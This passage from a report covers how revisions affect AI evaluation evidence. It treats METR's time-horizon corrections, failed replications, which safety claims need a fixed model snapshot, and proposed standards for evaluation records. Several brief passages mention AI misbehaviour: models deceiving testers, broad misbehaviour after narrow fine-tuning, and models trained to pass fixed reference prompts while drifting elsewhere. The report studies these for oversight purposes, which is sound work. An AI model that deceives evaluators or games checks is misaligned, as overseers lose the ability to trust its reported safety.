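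METR's change of task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did. That fits METR's view that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

### The mistake in the curve

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curve. Its software had not simply maximised L. For each model, it had maximised:

C × L − β²

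METR had set C to 10. The β² term penalises steep slopes. Such penalties, called regularisation, are commonly used to keep a fit from following noise too closely, but this one made every curve a little too flat.

Flattening a model's curve raises its 50% point if the model is strong and lowers it if the model is weak. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.8 and the curve still passes through the same 80% point, it reaches 50% at 11.3 hours. For a weak model, most of the data are failures on tasks beyond its horizon. If it succeeds on 20% of 16-minute tasks, the same change in slope lowers its horizon from 4 minutes to 2.8.

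Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected early models less. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added to the chart on February 20. The corrected figure is 11 hours 59 minutes. METR kept the penalty in its code but set C to 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

Both TH1 and TH1.1 used the penalty, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it probably made progress look slightly too fast. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, and there are six or seven doublings between the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The correction should therefore have lengthened the doubling time since 2023 by only a few per cent.

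For a single model near the top of the scale, other defensible choices matter more than this error did. METR's note applies several of them to Opus 4.6:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first reported | About 14.5 hours |
| Penalty removed | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Penalty removed, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Penalty removed, adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
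| Penalty removed, every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |

METR suspects that Opus 4.6's drop on private tasks reflects how much a few long tasks can move the result. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, which are all public and on which it did very well.

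The last row is an experiment with altered data. Oddly, turning a model's failures on easy tasks into successes lowers its horizon by a quarter. The formula predicts that a strong model will succeed almost every time on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Changing those failures to successes allows a steeper curve, which moves the 50% point back to shorter tasks.

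All of these values lie within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) works at METR, but she quotes that interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and says she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She still concluded that her January forecasts had been much too conservative. This is a reasonable use of such a rough measurement, since the result for Opus 4.6 came ten months before the end of the year she was forecasting.

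### Later versions

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In August, the latest entry in the update log on METR's time-horizon page was still the May one for the early Mythos Preview, with its 16-hour warning, and the page had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

On November 20, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models now complete tasks that take people about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so the problem with the long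 tasks in TH1.1 now affects most of the scale.

Two news reports on the update, Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give the original chart's doubling time as four months. The 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months. The four-month number probably came from TH1.1, which gave a similar figure for models since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like almost no change from four months but nearly twice the pace of seven, and neither comparison holds the tasks and the period constant.

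Another version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), adds Chris Painter to v1's author list. An online review calls the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Adding "Software" is a useful correction because time horizons differ greatly between fields. METR's follow-up work found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

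### What METR did well, and what citations leave out

METR handled the January revision better than most of the companies and benchmark maintainers discussed so far. Its page lets readers switch between TH1 and TH1.1, and it has published its analysis code and the data for both. It explained why it changed the tasks, showed old and new estimates side by side, and tested the two harnesses against each other. When it found a statistical error in its work, it published the faulty formula and listed other choices that would lower its headline numbers further. Outsiders such as Nguyen and Fithian could then propose a better curve using the same results.

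The March correction is harder to trace. The update log has one sentence about it, with no old or new values, and METR did not change the version number. "TH1.1" therefore refers to two sets of estimates, one from before March 3 and one from after. The estimates of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 are from the earlier set. METR's page also mixed versions. In August, its FAQ still listed GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, essentially the TH1 figure, although TH1.1 had raised it to more than three and a half hours.

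Someone who cites only "METR's time horizon" for GPT-5 could mean either figure. Growth rates are just as ambiguous. The TH1.1 release implies that horizons have grown annually by a factor of 3.6 since 2019, 6.9 since 2023 and 17 since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the release, puts the current factor at about ten, presumably because it fits the trend differently.

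A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Models usually finish these tasks much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that a company can safely hand over every shorter task, since METR's corrected curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of little more than one hour at the 80% success level.

A usable citation would read: "Claude Opus 4.6, 50% horizon of 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66), software tasks, TH1.1 as corrected on March 3, 2026." A citation for a growth rate would also need the first and last release dates of the models in the trend.

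## Do revisions make the whole body of evidence more or less reliable?

Each of METR's corrections improved its chart but also made figures that people had already quoted out of date. Across the whole field, constant revision could leave readers better or worse informed. One reason to expect the worse outcome is that many things have to stay fixed for an old result to support a claim about today's AI.

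### The argument from linked conditions

Suppose someone says today that model M refuses 98% of harmful requests, and relies on a paper from last year. The paper supports the claim only if four conditions hold:

1. The current version of the paper still reports 98%.
2. The model that users now reach under the name M is the one the researchers tested.
3. The benchmark still consists of the same requests.
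4. The grader still counts refusals in the same way.

To use invented numbers, if each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of holding and they fail independently, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Even though each condition is likely to hold, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one fails.

The 66% is the chance that the evidence still applies as published, not the chance that the claim is true, since M may still refuse 98% of requests after a change.

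Assuming that the links fail independently probably understates the chance that all four hold. When a company launches a new model, it often moves the alias, revises its tests and changes the grader at the same time. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an event that breaks all four links, and each link otherwise has about a 2.2% chance of failing independently. Each link still has a 90% chance of holding, but the chance that all four hold rises from 66% to 84%. If each link has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold can range from 60%, if no two failures coincide, to 90%, if all four links always fail together.

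Independent replications help more. If three studies support the same general claim, and each study's chain has a 66% chance of being intact, the chance that at least one is intact is about 96%. But safety studies often share a benchmark and a grader. If the three studies differ only in their texts and models, the figure falls to 80%, because a fault in the shared benchmark or grader undermines all three.

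The direction of the errors also matters. If the claim is that a model can complete a certain hacking task, an upgrade that makes the model stronger breaks the second link but leaves the claim true. If three-quarters of the broken chains involve a harmless change like this, the claim is wrong in at most 9% of cases. But if the claim is that the model *can't* complete the task, the same upgrades can make it false. Since capabilities mostly rise, old evidence that a model is dangerous tends to stay accurate longer than old evidence that it is too weak to be dangerous.

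Testing more models doesn't cancel out errors that all go in the same direction. In its March note on the time-horizon curve, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to its analysis would lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and that many would raise their 80% horizons. Measuring ten more models by the same method would produce the same errors in their estimates.

### What happened when researchers re-ran old studies

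Nobody has measured how often these links hold for AI safety papers. The closest evidence comes from software engineering. For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers with language-model experiments from two leading 2024 conferences and tried to repeat the experiments that used OpenAI's models.

| Stage | Papers |
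|---|---|
| Reviewed | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to supply complete, working code and data | 18 |
| Complete enough to run | 5 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |

The result is therefore zero out of five, not zero out of 85. The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500. For each measure, they calculated a 95% interval from their own runs and checked whether the published value fell inside it.

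The largest gap was in a study of GPT-4's ability to translate programs between programming languages. The original paper reported a success rate of 79.9% for Python programs, while the re-runs gave an interval of about 46% to 55%. In another study, a prompting method had improved GPT-3.5's summaries of code. In the re-run, it still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP worse.

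A study of software for reading computer logs had the best results, with 25 of 32 published values inside the interval and most of the others close to it. Angermeir and colleagues list it as one of only two studies that fixed the model version, but their text contradicts the listing for the other. This suggests fixed versions may help, but five studies are too few to show it, and the team found no feature that was associated with better results.

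Missing material caused most of the failures. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied too little to recover the experiment. Eight identified their models only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 more promising papers, six lacked necessary files, six had problems with the versions of supporting software, five had faulty code and five used retired models.

Retired models were the only cause specific to commercial AI. They made parts of two of the five studies that did run impossible to repeat. The other three papers that used retired models could not be run at all, but each also had another fault on the team's list. So most of the 64 studies that nobody could run were already incomplete when they were published, and would have been just as hard to repeat if OpenAI had never changed anything.

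Careful checking at publication doesn't guarantee that other people can reuse a paper's code later. The Association for Computing Machinery awards a badge to papers whose code is reusable, but about half of the papers with that badge didn't meet its requirements a year later, and some may never have met them.

The failed re-runs are hard to interpret. The translation study didn't specify which GPT-4 snapshot it used, so the team re-running it had to pick one. The original figure may have been wrong, the two groups may have tested different models, or some detail of the set-up may have differed. Re-running the original snapshot could have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI scheduled the last GPT-4 snapshot for shutdown in October 2026.

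Angermeir and colleagues argue that these changes matter, though some researchers would say that nobody needs to know what GPT-3.5 could do. If newer models did better on every task, the old results would at least be a lower limit on what AI can do. Readers can't count on that, because the team's re-runs of the translation and summary studies gave some lower scores than the originals. The team also points out that the papers were only a year old and that other research, including doctoral projects, builds on work of this kind.

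### A researcher re-examines his own study

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited one of his own studies from a few months earlier. He had asked eight open-weight models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, repeated each request several times, and ranked the models by how consistent their lists were.

The measurements ended on June 11, 2026. On August 17, Sarkar asked the hosting service for all 15 models named in the study, and ten were gone, including four of the eight in the ranking. He concludes that nobody can run the study again as specified. That is true of the hosted versions, but the models have open weights, so someone with enough hardware could probably still run many of them, though perhaps with different settings.

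Most of what weakened Sarkar's conclusions was unrelated to the retirements. He checked seven claims and assumptions, and only the claim about which model was least consistent kept strong support. That model stayed last in 99% of random resamples of the prompts, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%. Sarkar had also measured some models on the same prompt in more than one round. Two equally sensible rules for combining the rounds gave different results for four of the eight models, and the share of perfectly consistent cases was 28% under one rule and 20.5% under the other.

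Sarkar also withdrew an earlier version's finding that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, were structurally inaccessible. He now suspects that his own software caused the problem, because it timed out after 60 seconds and logged any slower answer as a failed connection. Models that reason at length before answering can easily take longer than that. He couldn't confirm this explanation because the service had retired the models.

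Sarkar could do most of the audit only because he had saved 293 raw outputs. He writes that half of the paper would be impossible to check from summary tables alone. Even with the outputs, he couldn't settle the question of the timeout. Nguyen and Fithian were likewise able to reanalyse METR's data because it was public.

### Which conclusions need a fixed model

Whether a lost model snapshot matters depends on what the researchers wanted to conclude. Michaelov and colleagues argue that any conclusion about a closed model assumes the model is stable, so that its past outputs are evidence about whatever later has the same name. If the provider can change the model, a finding reliably covers only the runs that the researchers made.

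| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? |
|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if its version is stable |
| Compare models | Only if, in addition, researchers can separate each model from the system around it |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if, in addition, the outputs carry enough information |
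| Explain a model's internal workings | No |

The condition about information would still apply even if providers froze every version. A researcher measuring a model's confidence in a medical diagnosis would normally look at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. A fully closed system returns only text, and a probability given in that text may not match the one the model computes. Open weights let researchers see the computed probabilities, and they are enough for every aim in the table except the last, which may also require the training data or code.

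The argument applies fully to a claim about one model, such as the claim that Fable 5.1 responds appropriately to 94% of simulated conversations about self-harm on claude.ai. A new system prompt could change that rate tomorrow, and tests on other models would not reveal the change. Michaelov and colleagues advise authors to report at least the approximate version and the date of the runs, which helps readers recognise when they definitely shouldn't assume the same behaviour.

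One general claim is that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave broadly. This is a claim about what is possible, so one well-documented case establishes it. The case remains evidence after the shutdown of GPT-4o, but readers still need good reason to believe the record and to believe that the language model itself produced the behaviour, rather than a filter or second model in the system.

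To show that such training *usually* has this effect, researchers have to measure many models. The argument about stable versions applies to each measurement, though it is much weaker for the set as a whole. An unannounced update might explain one odd result, but it is unlikely to explain the same pattern in models from several developers, including open-weight models.

### The case for revision

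Many changes fix problems, though every change counts as a loss in the four-link argument. When METR removed the penalty from its curve, the new horizons were closer to the truth, even though condition 1 failed for every quoted horizon.

The discovery also led METR to look for further mistakes. In its March note, METR compares eleven other ways of relating a task's length to a model's chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Giving every model the same slope predicted the results on left-out tasks better than METR's own method did. METR also estimated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The correction therefore came with a much better account of what the chart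 can and can't support, though a reader who saw only that METR had made an error might trust the chart less.

Revision improves the evidence only for people who go back to the source. A field in which nobody corrected anything would look more stable, but its errors would remain. As another invented example, suppose 20 of 100 published results are wrong, and revisions fix 12 of them but introduce one new mistake. The newest versions then contain nine wrong results, but someone who relies on copies of the original figures still has 20.

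Findings that recur across models are also fairly safe from the loss of any one of them. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is close to METR's. When the institute left out one model at a time, its estimate for the period before Claude Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend would hold even if one snapshot turned out to be mislabelled. This check can't detect a fault that affects all the models at once, such as human completion times that are too long. Those times are a shared dependency, like the common benchmark in the earlier illustration, and the institute has few of them for its six longest tasks.

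Researchers are often right to study the newest model. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once, according to Cotra. A team that had spent those months repeating METR's tests of Opus 4.5 would have learned whether the original result was right, but very little about the model people were about to use.

Both sides of the dispute over exact re-running have a point, because they have different purposes. Researchers need the original model snapshot, or at least its outputs, to check whether an experiment was sound. To find out whether a danger exists now, they need the current model, and the old experiment is useful mainly as a design to copy.

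### Which safety claims this rescues

| Claim | Does it need a fixed snapshot? |
|---|---|
| A model has deceived its testers in this situation | No, if the transcripts survive |
| This kind of training tends to cause misbehaviour | No, if the effect recurs across models |
| Capabilities are growing at about this rate | No, but the tasks must be comparable |
| Model M misbehaves in 2% of cases | Yes |
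| Model M is safe enough to release with these safeguards | Yes, and the safeguards must stay the same too |
| No current model can do this | No single one; someone must test every new model |

The defence of revision works well for the first three claims, which include much of what academic alignment research tries to show, but it is weak for the other claims, which are the ones companies and regulators act on.

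In its risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic argued that the model couldn't easily take over the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model automating research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines this argument. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

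Results from other companies' models can't fill this gap. Even if researchers showed that most models of the time couldn't replace a junior researcher, Opus 4.6 could still be an exception, and leading models are the most likely exceptions. Repeating the survey with a later model would provide evidence about that model. The argument also applies to less capable models, which should pose less of this particular risk, but it doesn't support releasing a more capable one.

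For a release decision, the pessimistic argument is roughly right. The evidence has to cover the weights and safeguards being released, and it has to come from a test that can still distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. Outsiders can seldom confirm even that the weights match.

### Did METR's corrections reach later work?

If the benefit of revision depends on whether people use the new figures, two of METR's are worth following: its January estimate of a 131-day doubling time since 2023, and its March estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. A work that gives a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019 isn't out of date, because that estimate stayed at 196 days.

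The January revision affected a well-known forecast. The AI Futures Project predicts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5 months.

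They cite METR's new task suite, results from newer models and their own further analysis as reasons. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thinks such an AI would need from three years to one. METR's revision clearly affected the forecast, but readers can't tell how much of the year-and-a-half shift came from it.

The revised figures also reached technical papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, converts the 131-day doubling time into a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year and builds a model of AI progress on it. The old figure of 165 days would have given about 1.53. The paper doesn't include the March correction, which matters little for the trend. It also pairs the 196-day figure with an interval that METR had calculated for the old suite. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review from November, gives doubling times of seven months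 since 2019 and about four since 2023, and says that the second comes from the revised tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also follows METR's later advice and excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its projection.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) still uses the old suite's horizon of about 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it identifies the suite as version 1.0, so readers can look up the newer figure of 60 minutes.

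*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026) does not reflect the revision. It applies the seven-month doubling time to the period since GPT-4's release in March 2023, for which even METR's original estimate was about five and a half months. Its curve passes through one hour at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A year later, the curve gives a little over three hours, while METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

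A similar gap appeared in policy writing. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 came out within days of METR's revision, probably too soon to use it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the report cited the seven-month doubling time and said that, at this rate, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. METR's existing estimate for Opus 4.5 was already almost five hours. The seven-month doubling time described the years since 2019 fairly well but was a poor basis for predicting the next year.

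The March correction also spread unevenly. Cotra gives 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and notes in a footnote that the figure was previously 14.5. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip), an explainer for people who work on policy, also gives 12 hours and warns that the number is noisy. But on April 2, a month after the correction, *Claude Opus 4.6 gets closer to automating an entire day* (Griffin, 2026) still said that the model could "reliably complete" tasks that take an expert nearly 15 hours. The number was out of date, and "reliably" was wrong even before the correction, because a 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

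These works are not a random sample, so they don't show what share of authors use the corrected figures. The works that do use them mostly took their numbers from METR's own releases or data.

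## What records of versions have been proposed, and what would they fix?

Someone who wants to check a safety result today has to piece its details together from a paper, a system card, a changelog and a list of retired models, and some details are in none of them. An evaluation record would state in one structured entry what the testers ran, on which version, how, and with what result. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several kinds of record, along with rules that would require authors and companies to supply the information.

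### A shared format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for test results and a public database that uses it. In one of its examples, LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the MMLU knowledge test in one harness and 48.8 in another. The database treats both scores as valid, and a field in each record names the harness.

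Each record covers one run of one model and has up to five parts:

| Part | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the result comes from a run or from a paper or leaderboard |
| Model | The developer and model name, and the service or local software that ran the model |
| Settings | Randomness (called temperature), length limits, tools and similar choices |
| Results | Each score, its scale, whether lower is better, the margin of error and any model used as grader |
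| Single answers (optional) | The prompt, answer, reference answer and score for every question |

The details about the score prevent a common confusion between units. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For Llama-2-7B on one standard text, the same predictions give a perplexity of 5.47 if the software averages over tokens and 8.79 if it averages over words. A reader who sees only "perplexity" could mistake the change of unit for a worse model.

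Storing a model's answer to each question can reveal faults that a total score hides. Each question gets a hash, computed from its text and reference answer. Batzner and colleagues used these hashes to compare published results for three open-weight models with their own re-runs on 14 tests. For one test, about matching product listings, the published results and the re-runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers but no questions in common. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order, so the same selection procedure had picked different products.

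Records in this format don't always contain enough information to explain the faults they reveal. On a reasoning test, Pythia-6.9B's published answers were empty and had scored zero because the model had begun each answer with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. Batzner and colleagues could see the empty answers in the converted records but had to go back to the harness's own files to find the reason.

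About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 others commented more informally. A detail got its own field only if someone already reported it somewhere, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to supply it. This makes the format easy to adopt but undemanding. For example, every record must include its creation date, while the test date is optional, even though the test date matters much more for a hosted model that can change from week to week.

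By May 4, 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The number of results overstates adoption, because 71% of them came from alphaXiv, a website built around arXiv papers, and most testers had not entered anything themselves. A record made afterwards also can't include what the original source left out. In 98% of the entries, the service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown. The number of models is probably too high, since the list of the most tested ones has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604.

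The rules for corrections are stricter than those of most company reports. Nobody edits a record once the database has accepted it. To correct an error, someone adds a new record, and the old one stays available with a link to it. If the source data were faulty, the maintainers add a retraction flag and a reason. Readers can therefore see the old value, which OpenAI's HealthBench change log omitted. Batzner and colleagues had not yet handled a dispute when they wrote these rules, so nobody knows how well the rules work. The maintainers don't decide which of two properly conducted tests is right.

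### Showing readers what is missing

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) add a layer of interpretation to this database. They combine its results with descriptions of the benchmarks and information about the models, then use software to look for gaps. They based the design on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with 12 people (10 according to their abstract).

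The software looks for the settings needed to repeat the test, measures how much of each benchmark's 28-field description is filled in, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result. It also flags scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations. Researchers see the names of the missing fields, while policy readers see a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

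When Reuel and colleagues applied the checks to about 102,000 public results, the gaps were large:

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Settings needed to repeat the test | At least one missing in 96.5% of cases |
| Description of the benchmark | 10.7% complete for the median benchmark |
| Who reported the result | Only one party for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs |
| Agreement where several organisations reported | Scores more than 5% apart in 94 of 181 groups |

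Developers and outsiders had both reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

The disagreement in 94 of 181 groups is harder to interpret, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. On a test of 200 questions, two runs of a model that averages 50% will often differ by that much. A flagged disagreement is a good reason to look at the set-ups, but it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

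The repeatability check covers temperature and the length limit, plus the harness, plan and limits for AI agents. It doesn't require an exact model snapshot, so a result for plain "GPT-4" could pass. The software also groups different names for a model, and Reuel and colleagues give `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as examples. This helps with duplicates like the two spellings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a result for `gpt-4` from April 2023 can't have come from the June snapshot, and merging the two would hide the difference that the ChatGPT drift paper measured.

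Reuel and colleagues provide a field that shows whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or replaced by a newer version. A reader of an old safety result would want to know this first. Developers have to volunteer the information, and the field was empty throughout the collection. Software can gather facts that have already been published, but someone has to be responsible for keeping the record up to date.

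### Standards for company reports

Two proposals from 2025 set out what evaluation reports should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. Developers would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, proposes that evaluators state who they are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work.

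Both proposals would make a system card easier to judge. For example, an outside tester required to describe its access to o1 would have had an obvious place to say that it had tested a near-final checkpoint. But Reuel and colleagues, comparing earlier formats with their own, find that neither proposal includes a data format for individual runs. Readers would get a better explanation of each test but would still have to copy scores by hand to compare them with another card's.

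### Rules for authors

Dong and colleagues, who found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, propose a checklist that authors would complete for each model they use. For every model, authors would give the exact version, its role in the study, the date they ran it, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. For a hosted model they would add four items:

- the access route, including the provider and any memory, search or tools
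- whether the provider still serves this version and when it plans to stop, with the date the authors checked
- a plan for after the model's retirement
- the number of requests and the approximate cost

Authors who run an open-weight model themselves would instead report the hardware, the exact revision of the weights, the numerical precision and the software versions.

Dong and colleagues compared this with four existing checklists, three from AI conferences and one for behavioural science. None of them covers a model's retirement date or what happens afterwards, and only the behavioural science checklist includes the date of access.

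To plan for a model's retirement, authors can release its raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report how the substitute performed, or state that exact replication will be impossible. The last option warns readers but doesn't preserve anything.

In a hypothetical study described in the paper, researchers send 45,000 requests to a GPT-4o snapshot for $11.25 and plan to publish every request and answer. OpenAI has already announced the snapshot's shutdown. Saving the outputs, one of the better options, adds hardly any work to a study of this size.

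A similar rule for papers would be to cite the version number and check for a newer version before publishing, to avoid repeating a withdrawn figure.

### Duties on providers

Authors can't report changes they don't know about. Abraham and Bucknall, whose audit found that outsiders couldn't match any provider's served model to its safety tests, therefore propose three events that would create a duty for the company:

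| Trigger | Examples | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Changed component | A new system prompt, filter, router, tool or computing limit | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

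The duty to disclose changed components looks the most practical, because a company knows when it has replaced a filter without measuring anything. The other two depend on thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall leave for others to settle. The drift trigger could catch changes that an overall score hides. In the earlier invented example, an update changed 60 of 1,000 outcomes without changing the refusal rate, and a 5% threshold would have caught it. But companies could train their models to behave consistently on the reference prompts and let them drift on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the reference prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, though they expect this to reduce the problem, not eliminate it.

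They also propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. This would remove the worry about terms of service that restrict benchmarking. Notifying the provider after the test would be safer than doing so before, since a company that expects a test could treat the requests differently. A safe harbour wouldn't help testers identify which snapshot had answered them, so it works best together with the disclosure duties.

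Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist, because the triggers would cost money, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to change a product quietly. They point out that aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-testing changes. But AI companies change their products far more often than those industries do, which is a good reason to reserve full re-testing for large changes.

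The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) already includes some requirements of this kind. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories must update their safety report if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of changes that could weaken that case include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before it offers the changed model. The updated report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. Signatories must also keep earlier versions of their technical documentation for ten years after a model's launch.

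In principle, this would fix several of the faults in company reports. But the full safety reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The duty to update also depends on whether a change is "material". Abraham and Bucknall object that governance frameworks rarely tie such words to a measurable change in behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. A company that rewrites its system prompt or replaces a filter still has to judge for itself whether the change counts.

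### A complete record

The following record combines these proposals for an invented test of an invented model M:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M refused 98.0% of harmful requests |
| Testers | A university group with no funding from the developer |
| Model | `m-2026-09-14`, a fixed snapshot |
| Access route | The developer's API, separate requests, no tools or memory |
| Other components | No system prompt; the developer's filters were on, version not disclosed |
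| Date of the test | October 12, 2026 |
| Tasks | HarmSet 2.1, all 1,000 requests, in English |
| Harness | RunKit 1.4.2, one attempt per request |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 2,000 tokens per answer |
| Grader | Open-weight model G, revision 7c1e, with version 3 of the marking instructions |
| Check on the grader | Agreed with human markers on 192 of 200 answers |
| Score | 980 of 1,000 refused; 95% interval 97.1% to 98.9%; higher is better |
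| Single answers | One file with all requests, answers and verdicts; public checksum, access for researchers on request |
| Paper | Version 2, November 3, 2026 |
| Status of the model | Still available on November 3, 2026; shutdown planned for September 2027 |
| After retirement | Others can re-grade the saved answers; open-weight model H scored 91% on the same test |
| Cost | About $12 |
| Corrections | Replaces a record of 98.9%, in which nine partly helpful answers counted as refusals; the old record remains available |

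Batzner and colleagues' format includes most of these fields. The retirement plan and the cost come from Dong and colleagues' checklist, and the row on other components reflects the disclosures that Abraham and Bucknall want from providers.

The entry "version not disclosed" is still useful because it identifies something that may have changed between tests. If another group gets 90% in December with the same snapshot, tasks and grader, a change in the filters is an obvious possible explanation for the different score. The model's name is also still only the developer's claim.

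### Why the single answers matter

Testers who keep the answers but not the rest of the record may see that something changed but not why. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 421 programming problems. One was the original model. The other two were trained further, one with rewards for code that passed tests and the other with rewards for code that a larger model approved.

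In both evaluations, a larger Qwen model read the code and judged whether it was correct, without running it. A problem counted as solved if the grader approved at least one of 32 attempts.

| Version | Invalid code, first run | Invalid code, second run | Grader's score, first run | Grader's score, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39% | 0.40% | 95.96% | 96.10% |
| Trained with tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.72% | 92.70% |
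| Trained with a model's approval | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.67% | 93.95% |

In the second run, about two-thirds of the trained models' answers could not run because they were not valid Python, usually due to an extra closing bracket. Yet the grader's scores fell by only about 3 points, and many readers would consider a result that close a successful replication.

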